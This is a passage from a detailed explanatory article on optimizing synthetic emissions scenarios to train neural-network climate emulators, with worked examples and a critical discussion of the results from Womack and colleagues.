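| 25 | 0 | 60 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The first two inputs are identical in years 5 and 25. Only the averages show that the emissions were recent in year 5 and two decades old in year 25.

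Each average behaves much like one of FaIR's temperature components, with emissions in place of forcing and a fixed response time. Because the averages already summarize past emissions, the network only has to learn how to combine them. It also doesn't need its own earlier predictions as input, so an error in one year can't carry over into the next.

The fixed timescales are also a limitation. The longest average covers 100 years, while FaIR's slowest temperature component has a default response time of 355 years. For timescales beyond 100 years, the network has only the cumulative total, which never decays. Womack and colleagues suggest that adding longer timescales could reduce an error they found in tests where CO2 emissions stop.

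### The network and its size

Before training, the software rescales every input by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If cumulative emissions in the training data average 1,500 gigatonnes with a standard deviation of 800, a value of 3,100 enters the network as 2. The single layer of sixteen tanh neurons then turns the rescaled inputs into that year's global temperature.

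With CO2 as the only agent, the network has 113 adjustable numbers: 80 input weights, 16 offsets, 16 output weights and one final constant. Five agents supply 25 inputs, so a network with the same 16 neurons would have 400 + 16 + 16 + 1 = 433 adjustable numbers. A 500-year training path provides 500 temperatures, but neighbouring years are so similar that these contain far less independent information than 500 unrelated values would.

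The S-shaped curve also makes such a network unreliable outside its training range. Tanh returns 0.96 for an input of 2 and 0.999 for an input of 4. Once a neuron is that close to its limit, higher emissions barely change its output. If most neurons get that close, the predicted temperature levels off even though the temperature in the climate model keeps rising. Training on a wide range of inputs makes this less likely.

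Womack and colleagues trained the baseline and optimized emulators for the same fixed number of steps, although the baseline has six scenarios to learn from. They tuned other settings separately for each emulator, which is fairer than giving one emulator settings that suit the other.

The researchers used a small network rather than a more powerful architecture, such as a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), because the optimization trains a new network for every update of the emissions path. A thousand updates in each of the 50 repetitions require 50,000 trained networks, which a laptop can handle if each network is small.

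The researchers regard their results as a conservative estimate of the method's potential, since a better architecture would probably predict more accurately. The results plausibly understate the achievable accuracy, but it is less certain that they understate the advantage over the six standard scenarios. A network with a better memory might also learn more from those scenarios, which could shrink the advantage.

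### More complex models that could take its place

The simple model produces only one temperature per year, so it can't show which emissions path would best train an emulator to predict rainfall or regional climate. Womack and colleagues propose investigating this with a differentiable model of intermediate complexity, such as JCM, the JAX Circulation Model.

JCM simulates winds, temperature, humidity, clouds and precipitation in three dimensions. Its default grid has 96 by 48 points and eight layers, with cells about 4 degrees wide. Davenport and colleagues have used it to simulate 100 years and calculated gradients through the whole simulation.

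However, the current version of JCM, 1.1, could not replace the simple model. It covers only the atmosphere, and the user has to supply the sea surface temperatures, so it cannot calculate how slowly the ocean warms, which is much of what the emulator has to learn. It also has no carbon cycle to turn CO2 emissions into concentrations. Davenport and colleagues are working to connect JCM to an ocean model called Veros and a land model called DifferLand.

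The computation would also be much larger. At JCM's default time step of 30 minutes, a 250-year run takes about 4.4 million steps, each covering almost 37,000 grid cells. The simple model needs 250 yearly steps and tracks only a few numbers. Working backwards through a long run also takes a lot of memory, unless the software saves only some of the intermediate states and recomputes the rest. Because weather is chaotic, an exact gradient over many decades may reflect chance weather more than the climate.

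NeuralGCM uses the same equations for large-scale air flow as JCM but replaces the rest of the atmospheric physics with a neural network. Davenport and colleagues note that it lacks the explicit physical schemes researchers need to study individual processes. It was also trained on past weather, so an extreme emissions path would take it outside its training data. Optimizing through such models is possible in principle. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) runs the same optimization loop through JCM, NeuralGCM and a third atmospheric model, but it concerns deliberate climate interventions, and JCM again runs with prescribed sea surface temperatures.

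Parts of full-scale models are becoming differentiable as well. *CLM-JAX v3.2.46* (2026) presents a JAX version of the Community Land Model, including its carbon, nitrogen and crop processes. Such translations need long tests. In this one, some differences in how the new code handled yearly totals appeared only after a full simulated year.

The DJ4Earth project instead makes Earth system models differentiable by transforming their code automatically. Womack and colleagues cite it when they warn that working backwards through a full-scale model would require a great deal of computation. They suggest a variant of their method that trains the emulator while the simulation runs and uses the gradient to choose the next emissions value. Their current method avoids the heavy computation by calculating gradients only in the simple model. A more complex model then runs the finished emissions path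 forwards, which requires no derivatives.

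## Optimizing one emissions scenario, step by step

The optimization treats each year's emissions as an adjustable number, just as training treats a network's weights. It is a bi-level optimization, which means that one search runs inside another. The inner search trains an emulator on the current emissions path. The outer search changes the path so that an emulator trained on it makes smaller errors on a target set, the scenarios the modeller wants the emulator to predict well.

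### The loop

One round of the procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the simple climate model on the current emissions path to get a temperature for every year.
2. Turn the path into the emulator's inputs, and rescale them using their mean and standard deviation on this path.
3. Reset the network to its starting weights and train it for a fixed number of steps to reproduce the temperatures.
4. Rescale the inputs of the target scenarios with the same mean and standard deviation, let the trained network predict their temperatures, and calculate its error.
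5. Work backwards from that error to find how it would change if the emissions in each single year were slightly higher.
6. Shift every year's emissions a little in the direction that reduces the error.
7. Return to step 1 with the new path.

The reset in step 3 makes the comparison fair. Without it, the network would keep what it had learned from earlier paths, and its performance would not depend on the current path alone. The target scenarios stay the same throughout, so the simple model has to simulate them only once.

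Womack and colleagues repeat the loop until it converges, meaning further updates bring little improvement. Zewe describes the stopping rule slightly differently, as a threshold that the emulator's error must reach.

The emulator never trains on the target scenarios, but its errors on them determine every change to the emissions path. The targets therefore don't provide an independent test of the emulator.

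### What the optimizer minimizes

In symbols, the search is for

U* = argmin L(U, θ(U), D)

U is the table of training emissions, with one row per forcing agent and one column per year. θ(U) stands for the network's weights after training on U, D is the target set, and L is the network's error on D. "Argmin" means the value of U that minimizes L.

The two searches measure error differently. During training, the network minimizes its mean squared error in degrees. The outer search uses the NRMSE, averaged over the N target scenarios:

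L = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ · RMSEᵢ / max|Tᵢ|

Tᵢ is the temperature change that the climate model calculates for scenario i, and the weight wᵢ depends on the scenario's length. Womack and colleagues include the weights so that short scenarios don't count for too much. One way to set them is to divide each scenario's length by the average length. Suppose one target lasts 750 years and has an NRMSE of 0.08, while another lasts 250 years and has an NRMSE of 0.04. The weights are then 1.5 and 0.5, and L is (1.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.04)/2, or 0.07, compared with 0.06 for an unweighted average.

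Because the two measures differ, training directly on the target scenarios does not guarantee the lowest L. Squared errors in degrees give most weight to the hottest scenarios, and a fixed number of training steps may be too few for the network to learn everything in its data. An optimized path can compensate for both. This may partly explain why an optimized emulator can beat the baseline emulator even on the baseline's own six training scenarios. Womack and colleagues attribute that result to a lack of variety in the standard scenarios.

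### A worked example with one weight

The whole loop fits into an example with one training value and one weight. Suppose the true response to emissions u is

y = u − 0.1u²

and the emulator is a straight line through zero, y = θu. The targets are u = 2 and u = 6, where the true responses are 1.6 and 2.4. The optimizer can choose only one value of u to train on.

The optimization starts at u = 1, where the true response is 0.9, so training gives θ = 0.9. On the two targets, this emulator predicts 1.8 and 5.4, which are off by 0.2 and 3.0, for a total squared error of 9.04. The slope of this error with respect to u is −3.68, so increasing u would reduce it. A step of size 0.5 raises u by 1.84, to 2.84. After retraining, θ is 0.716 and the total squared error falls to 3.62. Later updates work the same way.

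| Update | Training value u | Weight θ | Squared error on the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 9.04 |
| 1 | 2.84 | 0.716 | 3.62 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 0.606 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4.61 | 0.539 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.57 | 0.443 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 5.60 | 0.440 | 0.58 |

The best training value is u = 5.6, which matches neither target and leaves an error of 0.58. Training on u = 2 alone would leave an error of 5.76, and training on u = 6 alone would leave 0.64. Training on both targets would give θ = 0.44 and the same error of 0.58, but it would take two runs of the true model instead of one.

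### Tracing the error back to each year

In the real problem, the gradient has thousands of entries, one for each agent in each year. The chain rule splits it into parts:

dL/dU = (∂L/∂θ)(dθ/dU) + (∂L/∂X_D)(∂X_D/∂U)

dθ/dU = (∂θ/∂y)(∂y/∂U) + (∂θ/∂X)(∂X/∂U)

X stands for the emulator's training inputs, y for the training temperatures, and X_D for the rescaled inputs of the target scenarios. A change in emissions therefore affects the final error in three ways:

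- **Physics (∂y/∂U).** Extra CO2 in 2050 changes the temperatures that the simple climate model calculates for the following years, so the emulator trains on different answers.
- **Inputs (∂X/∂U).** The same extra CO2 also changes the cumulative total and the moving averages that the emulator receives for those years.
- **Normalization (∂X_D/∂U).** The software rescales the target scenarios with the mean and standard deviation of the training path, so a change in the path also changes the numbers that the trained network receives for the targets.

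The one-weight example contains the first two. Training sets θ = y/u. At u = 1, increasing u raises y at a rate of 0.8, which raises θ at the same rate. But dividing by a larger u lowers θ at a rate of 0.9, so the net rate is −0.1. The target error at that point rises at a rate of 36.8 per unit of θ, so its slope with respect to u is 36.8 × −0.1 = −3.68.

Both parts are necessary. If the software treated the training answer y as fixed, it would get a slope of −33.1, and the same step size would move u to 17.6. If it ignored the change in the input, the slope would be +29.4 and u would move in the wrong direction.

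The one-weight example leaves out the rescaling used in the earlier example of cumulative emissions. In that example, the average was 1,500 gigatonnes and the standard deviation was 800, so 3,100 gigatonnes entered the network as 2. If an update widens the swings of the training path and raises the standard deviation to 1,000, the same value enters as 1.6, where the S-shaped curve is steeper and the network responds more strongly to changes in its input.

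The one-weight example also skips the hardest part, because a formula gives its trained weight directly. A neural network reaches its weights through many small updates:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − α∇L_train(θ(k), X, y)

Here α is the size of a training step, and the last term is the gradient of the training error. Each new set of weights depends on the previous set and on the training data, so the data influence the result at every step. Automatic differentiation works backward through the updates, from the last to the first, and uses the weights from each step. For a network with 113 weights trained for 1,000 steps, that means storing 113,000 numbers, which take up less than half a megabyte.

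### From constant emissions to a path that teaches

Womack and colleagues illustrate the procedure with CO2 as the only agent and a single target, the high-emissions scenario H-ext. They start from constant emissions of 50 gigatonnes of CO2 a year, somewhat more than the world emits now.

An emulator trained on this path predicts the warming in H-ext poorly. On a constant path, the previous year's emissions are always the same and the cumulative total only rises. The network gets no example of what happens when emissions speed up, slow down or fall, all of which occur in H-ext.

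The researchers then update the path 1,000 times, after which the emulator's temperatures for H-ext match those of the simple climate model almost perfectly. The final training path resembles H-ext in some respects, such as changes in the direction and curvature of emissions, but does not reproduce it. From this, the researchers conclude that the optimization finds the physical features an emulator needs instead of copying the target.

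The illustration supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that the gradient works and that copying the target isn't necessary, but a path can differ from its target without helping the emulator learn the physics. In the one-weight example, the best training value also differs from both targets, yet the emulator trained on it predicts 0.88 at u = 2, where the true response is 1.6. Its weight is a good compromise for two points and contains no information about the curve between them. Only tests on other scenarios can show whether a climate emulator has learned something more general.

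With several targets, the error may not fall at every update. In the methane-only experiment, Womack and colleagues observed brief spikes in the error, which they attribute to trade-offs between scenarios. A change that helps across the whole target set can temporarily make some predictions worse.

### What rapid swings reveal

The finished paths vary far more quickly than policy scenarios do. Zewe writes that the algorithm could, for example, sharply increase CO2 emissions in 2050 or rapidly decrease methane in 2037. In the same article, Womack says that "high-frequency wiggles and oscillations" let the emulator extract much more information about the climate system.

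One reason is that swings of different speeds act on different parts of the climate. If the forcing rises and falls regularly with a period of P years, a component with response time τ rises and falls by

a / √(1 + (2πτ/P)²)

where a is its long-run warming per unit of forcing. The table applies this to the two-component climate used earlier, in which each component eventually warms by 0.5 °C per unit of forcing. The figures are in °C for a swing of one unit above and below the average.

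| Period of the swing | Fast component (4 years) | Slow component (200 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| 50 years | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 500 years | 0.50 | 0.18 |

A ten-year swing in emissions shows the fast component almost by itself, while the slow component appears only in swings that last for centuries. An emissions path therefore needs both rapid and slow changes to train the emulator well.

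Rapid swings in emissions also help the network distinguish between its inputs. If emissions rise by 1 gigatonne a year for a long time, the 5-year moving average stays about 4.5 gigatonnes below current emissions, and the 30-year average about 29.5 below. All three rise at the same rate, so the network can't learn which of them the temperature follows. If emissions suddenly double for three years and then drop back, the previous year's value jumps, the 5-year average rises partway, and the 30-year average hardly moves. If the temperature hardly moves either, the network learns to give little weight to the previous year's CO2 emissions.

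Rapid swings in CO2 emissions have little effect on temperature. The gas accumulates, so a few years of high emissions followed by a few years of low emissions change the concentration only slightly. If emissions swing 50 gigatonnes a year above and below their average, the temperature moves by only about 0.025 °C when the period is 10 years, but by about 0.4 °C when it is 100 years. These figures assume FaIR's default reservoirs and response times, α fixed at 1, and a concentration of around 400 ppm.

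The simple climate model has no random weather, so an emulator can learn from a temperature signal as small as 0.025 °C. In a full-scale model, year-to-year variation of about 0.117 °C would largely hide a signal of that size in any one cycle. Averaging over an ensemble, or over many cycles, would recover some of the signal. The fastest wiggles in an optimized CO2 path may therefore be less useful for training an emulator of a full-scale model than one of the simple model.

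### Why the path doesn't have to be realistic

"We don't care so much if the training scenarios are realistic," Womack told Zewe. Their only purpose is to produce pairs of emissions and temperatures from which the emulator can learn how temperature depends on past emissions. Even an impossible emissions path can do this, because the climate model applies the same equations to it as to a plausible one.

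This holds only as far as the climate model can be trusted. The update rule sets no limit on how high or low emissions can go, and modellers tune their models mainly to past and plausible conditions. Womack and colleagues acknowledge that their paths push climate models outside this range. They see a possible benefit in this, since running several models on such a path could show where the models' assumptions fail. The risk for training is that if a climate model responds wrongly to an extreme path, the emulator will learn the wrong response.

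### Settings

**Learning rates.** The size of an update depends on the gradient and on a learning rate, which was 0.5 in the one-weight example. In practice, each agent needs its own learning rate, because the gradients for different agents can differ by several orders of magnitude. This is partly because CO2 emissions are measured in gigatonnes and those of the other agents in megatonnes. A single rate that suited one agent could leave another's emissions almost unchanged or make them swing wildly from one update to the next.

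**Momentum.** The optimizer also carries over part of its previous movement:

v(n+1) = μv(n) + ∇L

U(n+1) = U(n) − ηv(n+1)

The learning rate is η, and μ determines how much of the earlier movement carries over. With μ = 0.5, the one-weight example would go from 1 to 2.84 as before, but the second update would take it to 4.86 instead of 3.94. The third would overshoot the best value and reach 6.17, and the gradient would then pull it back. Momentum speeds up progress when successive gradients point in the same direction and averages out some of the noise when they don't.

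The loss L has no term for smoothness. A modeller who needs a smooth path could add a penalty on year-to-year changes, such as λΣ(U(t+1) − U(t))², where a larger λ gives a smoother path. The penalty would remove some of the rapid variation that makes the path useful, so the modeller has to weigh smoothness against accuracy.

The smoothness of the optimized path also depends on the moving averages that the emulator takes as inputs. Womack varied their timescales in an earlier version of the CO2 experiments that started from constant emissions. With averages over 1, 5 and 10 years, the path had both fast and slow variations, and the error fell fastest. With averages over 50, 100 and 200 years, the path changed little and the error fell most slowly. The shape of an optimized scenario therefore depends on the emulator as well as on the climate.

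**Length and number of runs.** The modeller fixes the number of scenarios and the years in each before optimizing. Except in part of the work with MESM, Womack and colleagues optimize one path of fixed length, as if a modelling centre could run only one simulation. They point out that the result is optimal only under that limit. If a centre could run three simulations, the best set might consist of three specialized paths, none of which would be the best choice alone. A short path also cannot reveal a slow timescale. The researchers leave open how a centre should divide a fixed number of simulated years between longer runs and more runs.

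Anyone who uses the method with a different emulator will probably have to retune these settings. Womack tuned them for a network with a single layer of sixteen neurons. With the same settings but eight neurons, or two layers of sixteen, the optimization from constant emissions failed to converge. He suspects that the size of the gradients depends strongly on the architecture.

Even with good settings, gradient descent finds only a local optimum, a path that small changes cannot improve, though a very different path might be better.

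### Computing cost

Womack did all the training for the simple climate model on the processor of a MacBook Pro with an M1 chip. By a rough estimate, if the network trains for 1,000 steps on a 500-year path, one round of the loop, including the backward pass, takes on the order of a billion arithmetic operations. A laptop can do that in about a second or less, so 1,000 updates might take a few minutes to a quarter of an hour. With all five agents, Womack continued for about 10,000 updates.

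The final study repeated its experiments many times and also used MESM, and Womack and colleagues thank two MIT computing services for their resources. The laptop figure therefore covers only the work on the simple model.

Running the same loop with an ESM would be impractical. At 10 to 20 simulated years per day, a single 500-year run takes 25 to 50 days, so a thousand updates would take roughly 70 to 140 years, not counting the backward passes. Parallel computing wouldn't shorten this much, because each update depends on the result of the previous one.

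### Where the idea comes from

Womack and colleagues describe their method as a form of optimal experimental design and cite a 2010 review by the statistician Valerii Fedorov. Optimal experimental design means choosing the measurements that will give the most information for a fixed effort. A standard example is fitting a straight line to noisy measurements between x = −1 and x = 1. Taking half of the measurements at each end gives the estimated slope one-third of the variance it would have if the measurements were spread evenly over the range.

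Measuring at the two ends works only if the relationship is a straight line, because those measurements cannot reveal a curve between the ends. With nonlinear models, the best design also depends on the quantities that the experiment is supposed to measure. The MIT method uses the simple climate model to estimate those quantities provisionally. The resulting emissions path is a good design for a more complex climate only to the extent that the more complex climate responds like the simple model.

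Climate researchers have also used optimal design for other purposes. In one proof of concept with an idealized atmospheric model, an algorithm selected where to collect high-resolution data for calibrating the model's treatment of convection. It concentrated on the belt of heavy rain near the equator, where the data reduced uncertainty most.

The machine-learning side of the method goes back at least to Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015). In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, they worked backwards through a network's training to calculate how its final error depended on the training settings. They also created a small training set from scratch by treating the pixels of its images as adjustable settings.

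In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) developed this into a technique for compressing data. They replaced the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ten synthetic images, one for each digit. A network trained on those ten images for a few steps came close to its normal accuracy, provided it started from the particular weights used in the optimization. The climate method also resets its network to set starting weights in every round, so a path could end up suited only to those weights. It is therefore important to test the path on newly trained emulators.

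Following a training process backwards becomes difficult for large networks, because storing the weights after each of 1,000 steps would take about four terabytes for a network with a billion weights. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to calculate metagradients, which measure how the outcome of training changes with its settings, using less storage. They used metagradients for tasks such as selecting training data and setting learning rates. They also found that metagradients are useful only if the outcome changes smoothly with the settings, and showed how to modify training to make it smoother. Their work suggests that the MIT method could be extended to much larger emulators, although nobody has yet shown this for climate.

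The climate method differs from dataset distillation mainly in where the training answers come from. In distillation, a synthetic image of a seven keeps the label "seven" however the optimizer changes its pixels, though some later versions let the optimizer adjust the labels too. In the climate method, the optimizer controls only the emissions. The simple climate model recalculates the temperatures after every update, and the gradient includes a physics term for how they will respond to a change in emissions. Womack and colleagues emphasize another difference, which is that distillation summarizes an existing dataset while their method creates new data for a chosen target.

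Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker had already put a simulator inside such a loop in *Learning To Simulate* (2018). They adjusted the settings of a simulator that produced labelled images so that networks trained on the images would become more accurate. They used reinforcement learning, which improves the settings by trial and error and needs no derivatives of the simulator. Womack and colleagues instead use exact derivatives of a physical model, which makes it practical to adjust thousands of yearly emissions values at once.

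The optimized scenario is also easier to reuse than a distilled dataset, because a simulator computes the temperatures. A modeller can discard the simple model's temperatures and run the same emissions path through another climate model to get new ones.

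## Choosing the target scenarios and the starting guess

The target scenarios and starting guess, which a modeller chooses before the first update, largely determine whether the optimization helps. Womack and colleagues compared several target sets on the simple climate model with one forcing agent at a time. Depending on the choice, the resulting emulator was much better or far worse than the baseline.

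### The target sets

For CO2 alone, the researchers used four sets of scenarios and a fifth that combines them. They optimized one training path for each set, starting from constant emissions. They then trained an emulator on each path and compared its NRMSE with the baseline emulator's on all the sets.

| Target set | Scenarios | Sets left for an independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Priority 1 | The six standard policy scenarios | Priority 2, DECK, CS3 |
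| Priority 2 | Five policy scenarios that run to 2500 | Priority 1, DECK, CS3 |
| DECK | An abrupt quadrupling of CO2, and a rise of 1% a year until it has quadrupled | Priority 1, Priority 2, CS3 |
| CS3 | Two scenarios from MIT's Center for Sustainability Science and Strategy: Current Trends, and Accelerated Actions, which has an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C | Priority 1, Priority 2, DECK |
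| All | All of the above | None |

Four of the Priority 2 scenarios extend the Medium, Medium-Low, Low and Very Low after High Overshoot paths. The fifth, High Overshoot, has radical emissions cuts after 2100 and reaches net zero in 2160. Van Vuuren and colleagues plan these long extensions so that researchers can study slow climate processes and learn which changes are reversible.

### Information leakage

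Information leakage occurs when the scenarios used to shape an emulator overlap with those used to evaluate it. In the earlier one-weight example, which fits a straight line to a curve, an optimizer with u = 2 as its only target would choose u = 2 for training, and the line would match the curve perfectly there. The line's poor fit would show only at u = 6, where the squared error is 5.76.

The last column of the table lists the scores free of this problem. An emulator optimized for Priority 1 can be tested fairly on the other three sets, but one optimized for all sets can't be tested fairly in this experiment. Zewe reports that the MIT emulator accurately predicts scenarios "it did not see during training". That is literally true even of the emulator optimized for all sets, but those scenarios shaped its training path.

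An average over all scenarios can improve just because it includes the emulator's own targets. Suppose the baseline has an NRMSE of 0.10 on each of the fifteen scenarios, and an emulator optimized for CS3 cuts this to 0.02 on its two targets but leaves the other thirteen unchanged. Its mean error still falls by 11%, to 0.089. Womack and colleagues found a similar case with CO2. Optimizing for CS3 improved the average, but they attribute the gain to the CS3 scenarios themselves and do not consider the emulator robust.

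Priority 1 and Priority 2 also overlap in a subtler way. The extended Medium scenario follows the ordinary Medium scenario until that one ends, and High Overshoot branches off from the High path. Training an emulator on Priority 1 therefore includes the early part of every Priority 2 scenario. The baseline emulator has the same advantage, so the comparison is still fair, but Priority 2 mainly tests the emulators on the later centuries.

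### Results for CO2 alone

In the middle half of the 50 runs, optimizing for all sets reduced the average error by 43–53% compared with the baseline. A quarter of the runs reduced it by less than 43%. Optimizing for all sets gave the largest average improvement, but every scenario in the average was also a target.

Optimizing for Priority 1 gave nearly as much, 37–46%, and this result is more convincing because neither emulator has an unfair advantage in the choice of data. Both draw on the same six scenarios, which the baseline trains on and the optimizer uses as targets. Priority 2, DECK and CS3 are new to both emulators, but the average also includes Priority 1, so it is not a pure test on unseen scenarios.

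On Priority 1, the specialized emulator improved on the baseline by 39–53% and the emulator optimized for all sets by 34–48%. Optimizing for the wider target set therefore reduced accuracy on the standard scenarios only slightly.

These percentages can mislead because improvements are capped at 100%, while deteriorations have no limit. If the baseline's NRMSE is 0.05, a perfect emulator scores +100% and one with an NRMSE of 0.20 scores −300%. A tiny absolute loss can also look large when the baseline is already very accurate. An increase in NRMSE from 0.005 to 0.010 counts as −100%, although both emulators would be good enough for most purposes.

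### Gentle policy paths and an abrupt shock

Using only policy scenarios as targets did not improve predictions for the DECK experiments and sometimes made them worse. Optimizing for the DECK reduced accuracy on all the other sets.

Womack and colleagues trace the conflict to the abrupt quadrupling of CO2. To reproduce this experiment with emissions, a modeller has to raise the concentration from 278 to 1,112 ppm at once. At 0.128 ppm per gigatonne, that takes about 6,500 gigatonnes of CO2 in one year, more than a hundred times what the world emits now. Emissions then have to replace the CO2 that leaves the air. With FaIR's default reservoirs and α fixed at 1, that takes about 400 gigatonnes in the following year and less each year after that. Warming reaches 4 °C in roughly 50 years, while other high-warming scenarios take about 200.

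Rescaling the inputs probably makes it harder for one training path to suit both kinds of scenario. If yearly emissions on the training path average 20 gigatonnes with a standard deviation of 30, the pulse of 6,500 gigatonnes enters the network as 216, where the S-shaped curves are completely flat. A training path with a standard deviation of 600 would bring the pulse down to about 11. But the difference between emitting 10 and 40 gigatonnes a year would then shrink from 1 to 0.05, and a small network with a fixed number of training steps might barely learn to distinguish an ambitious climate policy from a weak one.

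This result is consistent with the experiments on miniature climates, in which a sudden step was the best training path for several techniques. Those emulators trained on the step. Here the step is a target, and the optimizer can choose any training path. A path that is good for predicting a shock may lack the gradual changes that occur in policy scenarios.

Accuracy gains on the abrupt quadrupling experiment were uncertain even when it was among the targets. When Womack and colleagues optimized for all sets, the change in accuracy on this experiment ranged from −15% to +30%. A quarter of the runs were therefore at least 15% worse than the baseline. No other target set gave a mostly positive result on this experiment, so the researchers recommend including the idealized scenarios if an emulator has to handle such shocks. The uncertainty may be partly due to the loss function, which weights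 scenarios by length, so a short idealized run counts for less than a policy scenario that continues to 2500.

### Why two targets are too few

The DECK set's small size makes its problems worse. A 500-year path for CO2 has 500 adjustable values, and two smooth temperature curves barely constrain them. Many paths can produce a network that reproduces both curves, but most of these networks may be wrong about everything else. Womack and colleagues therefore attribute much of the problem to overfitting.

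CS3 also contains only two scenarios, but optimizing for it improved accuracy on Priority 2 by 3–21%. The researchers say this is because the CS3 paths resemble those in Priority 2. The number of targets therefore matters less if they resemble the scenarios the emulator will have to predict. This is of limited help to modellers who don't know which scenarios users will request in a few years.

### Methane, sulfur and the other agents

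In his thesis, Womack repeated the experiments with each of the other four agents alone. Optimizing for all sets improved the average for every agent, most for black carbon and least for sulfur. He suspects that black carbon gained so much partly because its baseline was weak, with inputs or an architecture that may not suit that agent. A better design might narrow the gap without changing the training data. Optimizing for CS3 led to overfitting for methane, nitrous oxide and sulfur, but not for black carbon.

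The clearest failure came with methane and Priority 2, where the optimized emulator did not beat the baseline on any set, including the one Womack had optimized it for. He explains that the baseline was already accurate on these methane scenarios and that the target set was ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the emissions path or the optimizer's settings had large effects on the result. The optimizer kept jumping between solutions without settling on a good one.

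Womack suggests that the cause may be methane's variable decay time, which has more influence in long scenarios. If 10% more methane in the air lengthened its decay time by about 3%, a permanent 10% rise in emissions would eventually raise the amount in the air by about 15%, because the methane would also last longer. A small change in the training path can therefore noticeably change what the network learns about this feedback. Adding the other sets to the targets solved the problem, so using only long scenarios as targets seems risky for methane.

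The gain for sulfur, by contrast, was small, which Womack attributes to the baseline already being almost as good as it can be. He argues that in the simple model, the temperature response to sulfur is nearly proportional to emissions and almost immediate, so the standard scenarios already contain enough information to learn it.

This explanation fits the forcing better than the temperature. Sulfur particles leave the air quickly, but their forcing acts on the same three temperature components as CO2's. With FaIR's default constants, less than half of the eventual temperature change occurs within ten years. The network's task is still easier than with CO2, because it doesn't have to learn how emissions build up in the air.

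A strong baseline explains why there was little to gain, but not why some results were worse. For sulfur, optimizing for all sets failed to improve accuracy on Priority 1, and optimizing for other target sets often made the emulator less accurate than the baseline trained on six ordinary scenarios. The absolute losses may be small, but someone who needs an emulator only for sulfur would have little reason to use the method.

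### How an emulator can beat a "lower bound"

On Priority 1, the optimized emulator is compared with a baseline trained on exactly those scenarios. Womack and colleagues call the baseline's error there its theoretical lower bound, since a network usually does best on its own training data. The optimized emulator's error was still 39–53% lower than the baseline's, and it was also lower when all five agents were active.

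The term is misleading because it describes the best score to expect from the baseline as the researchers trained it, not the lowest error a network of this size could reach. If the optimized emulator does better with the same sixteen neurons, there must be weights that predict Priority 1 more accurately, and the baseline's training did not find them.

Part of the reason may be that the baseline minimizes squared error, while the researchers report NRMSE. The one-weight example shows the effect of this difference. Each target in the example is a single point, so its normalized error is the size of the error divided by the true response.

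| Training data | Weight θ | Total squared error | Normalized error at u = 2 | Normalized error at u = 6 | Mean normalized error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both targets | 0.44 | 0.58 | 45% | 10% | 27.5% |
| Only u = 6 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 50% | 0% | 25% |

Training on one point improves the reported score by 9% compared with training on both, but gives a worse squared error. The score improves because the single point happens to push the weight towards a value that scores better, not because it contains additional information about the curve.

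The fixed number of training steps may matter as well. In policy scenarios, the moving averages of emissions tend to rise and fall together, and gradient descent is slow to separate inputs that are so similar. With two rescaled inputs and a linear emulator, each step multiplies the remaining error in the difference between their weights by

1 − α(1 − r)

where α is the step size and r is the correlation between the inputs. With α = 0.1 and r = 0.99, the factor is 0.999, and 37% of the error remains after 1,000 steps. With r = 0.5, the factor is 0.95, and less than 0.01% remains after only 200 steps. An optimized path with more varied emissions can therefore make the same network train much faster. That is a real advantage of the data, but a modeller could get some of it by training the baseline for longer or with a better algorithm.

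The optimizer also does far more computation to fit the targets than the baseline's training does. After 1,000 updates, it has run 1,000 times as many training steps and has tuned the emissions path to the result that this particular training routine produces. Because it can adjust 500 emissions values and the network has only 113 weights, it may be able to steer the network to a wide range of weights. If so, optimizing for Priority 1 is partly an indirect and very thorough way of training on it.

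This affects the study's main claim, stated in the abstract by Womack and colleagues, that the low diversity of existing scenarios "places a ceiling on predictive skill". On Priority 1, the baseline was limited by how well the network could use the data in the available training steps and by the measure it minimized. Missing data cannot have been the limit, because the baseline had every emission and temperature it needed to reproduce those scenarios.

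A lack of variety could well be the main problem on unseen scenarios, but a poorly fitted baseline would also do worse on them. If missing information were the main cause, we would expect a larger gain on scenarios the baseline had never seen, yet the average gain of 37–46% is no larger than the gain on Priority 1. The comparison is rough because the average includes Priority 1 itself and the DECK experiments, where this emulator did not improve, but it suggests that better fitting accounts for a good part of the result. The claim in the paper's significance statement that training data "can be a limiting factor" fits this evidence better than the abstract does.

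A modeller could distinguish between the two explanations by training a baseline directly on the NRMSE until its error stopped falling. If the optimized emulator still did better on unseen scenarios, that would be much stronger evidence that the standard data had limited the baseline's accuracy.

### Three starting guesses

Womack tested how much the result depends on the starting guess with three CO2 paths: constant emissions, a bell-shaped rise and fall, and a sine wave with a period of 175 years. He ran 1,000 updates from each and scored the emulators on the policy scenarios, the DECK and CS3 together.

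All three optimized emulators beat the baseline, but the final paths looked quite different. The constant start improved fastest. The sine wave improved slowly at first and had nearly caught up by the thousandth update. The bell-shaped path was about as good as the baseline before any optimization, but then improved more slowly, probably because a smaller error gave smaller gradients.

The optimizer added rapid bends to the constant and bell-shaped paths. It mostly kept the period of the sine wave and changed the height of individual peaks, so much of the final sine-based path comes from the modeller's choice of period.

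A sine wave is a useful starting guess because it makes the network's inputs peak at different times. If the wave has a period of 175 years, the 5-year moving average peaks about 5 years after emissions do, the 30-year average about 23 years after, and the 100-year average about 36 years after. The network can then learn from the first round which combination of averages matches the temperature's own delay. On a constant path, the standard deviation of the previous year's emissions is close to zero. The software then divides the inputs of the target scenarios by a tiny number, which can produce enormous input values and unreliable gradients for the optimizer.

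Random variation in training leads to slightly different paths even from the same starting guess, so Womack suspects there are infinitely many good training scenarios. If so, a modelling centre doesn't have to find a unique best path, but it still has to choose one, and the simple model may not show which would work best in other models. The starting guess made more difference when the researchers used the paths in MESM.

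### Network size and inputs

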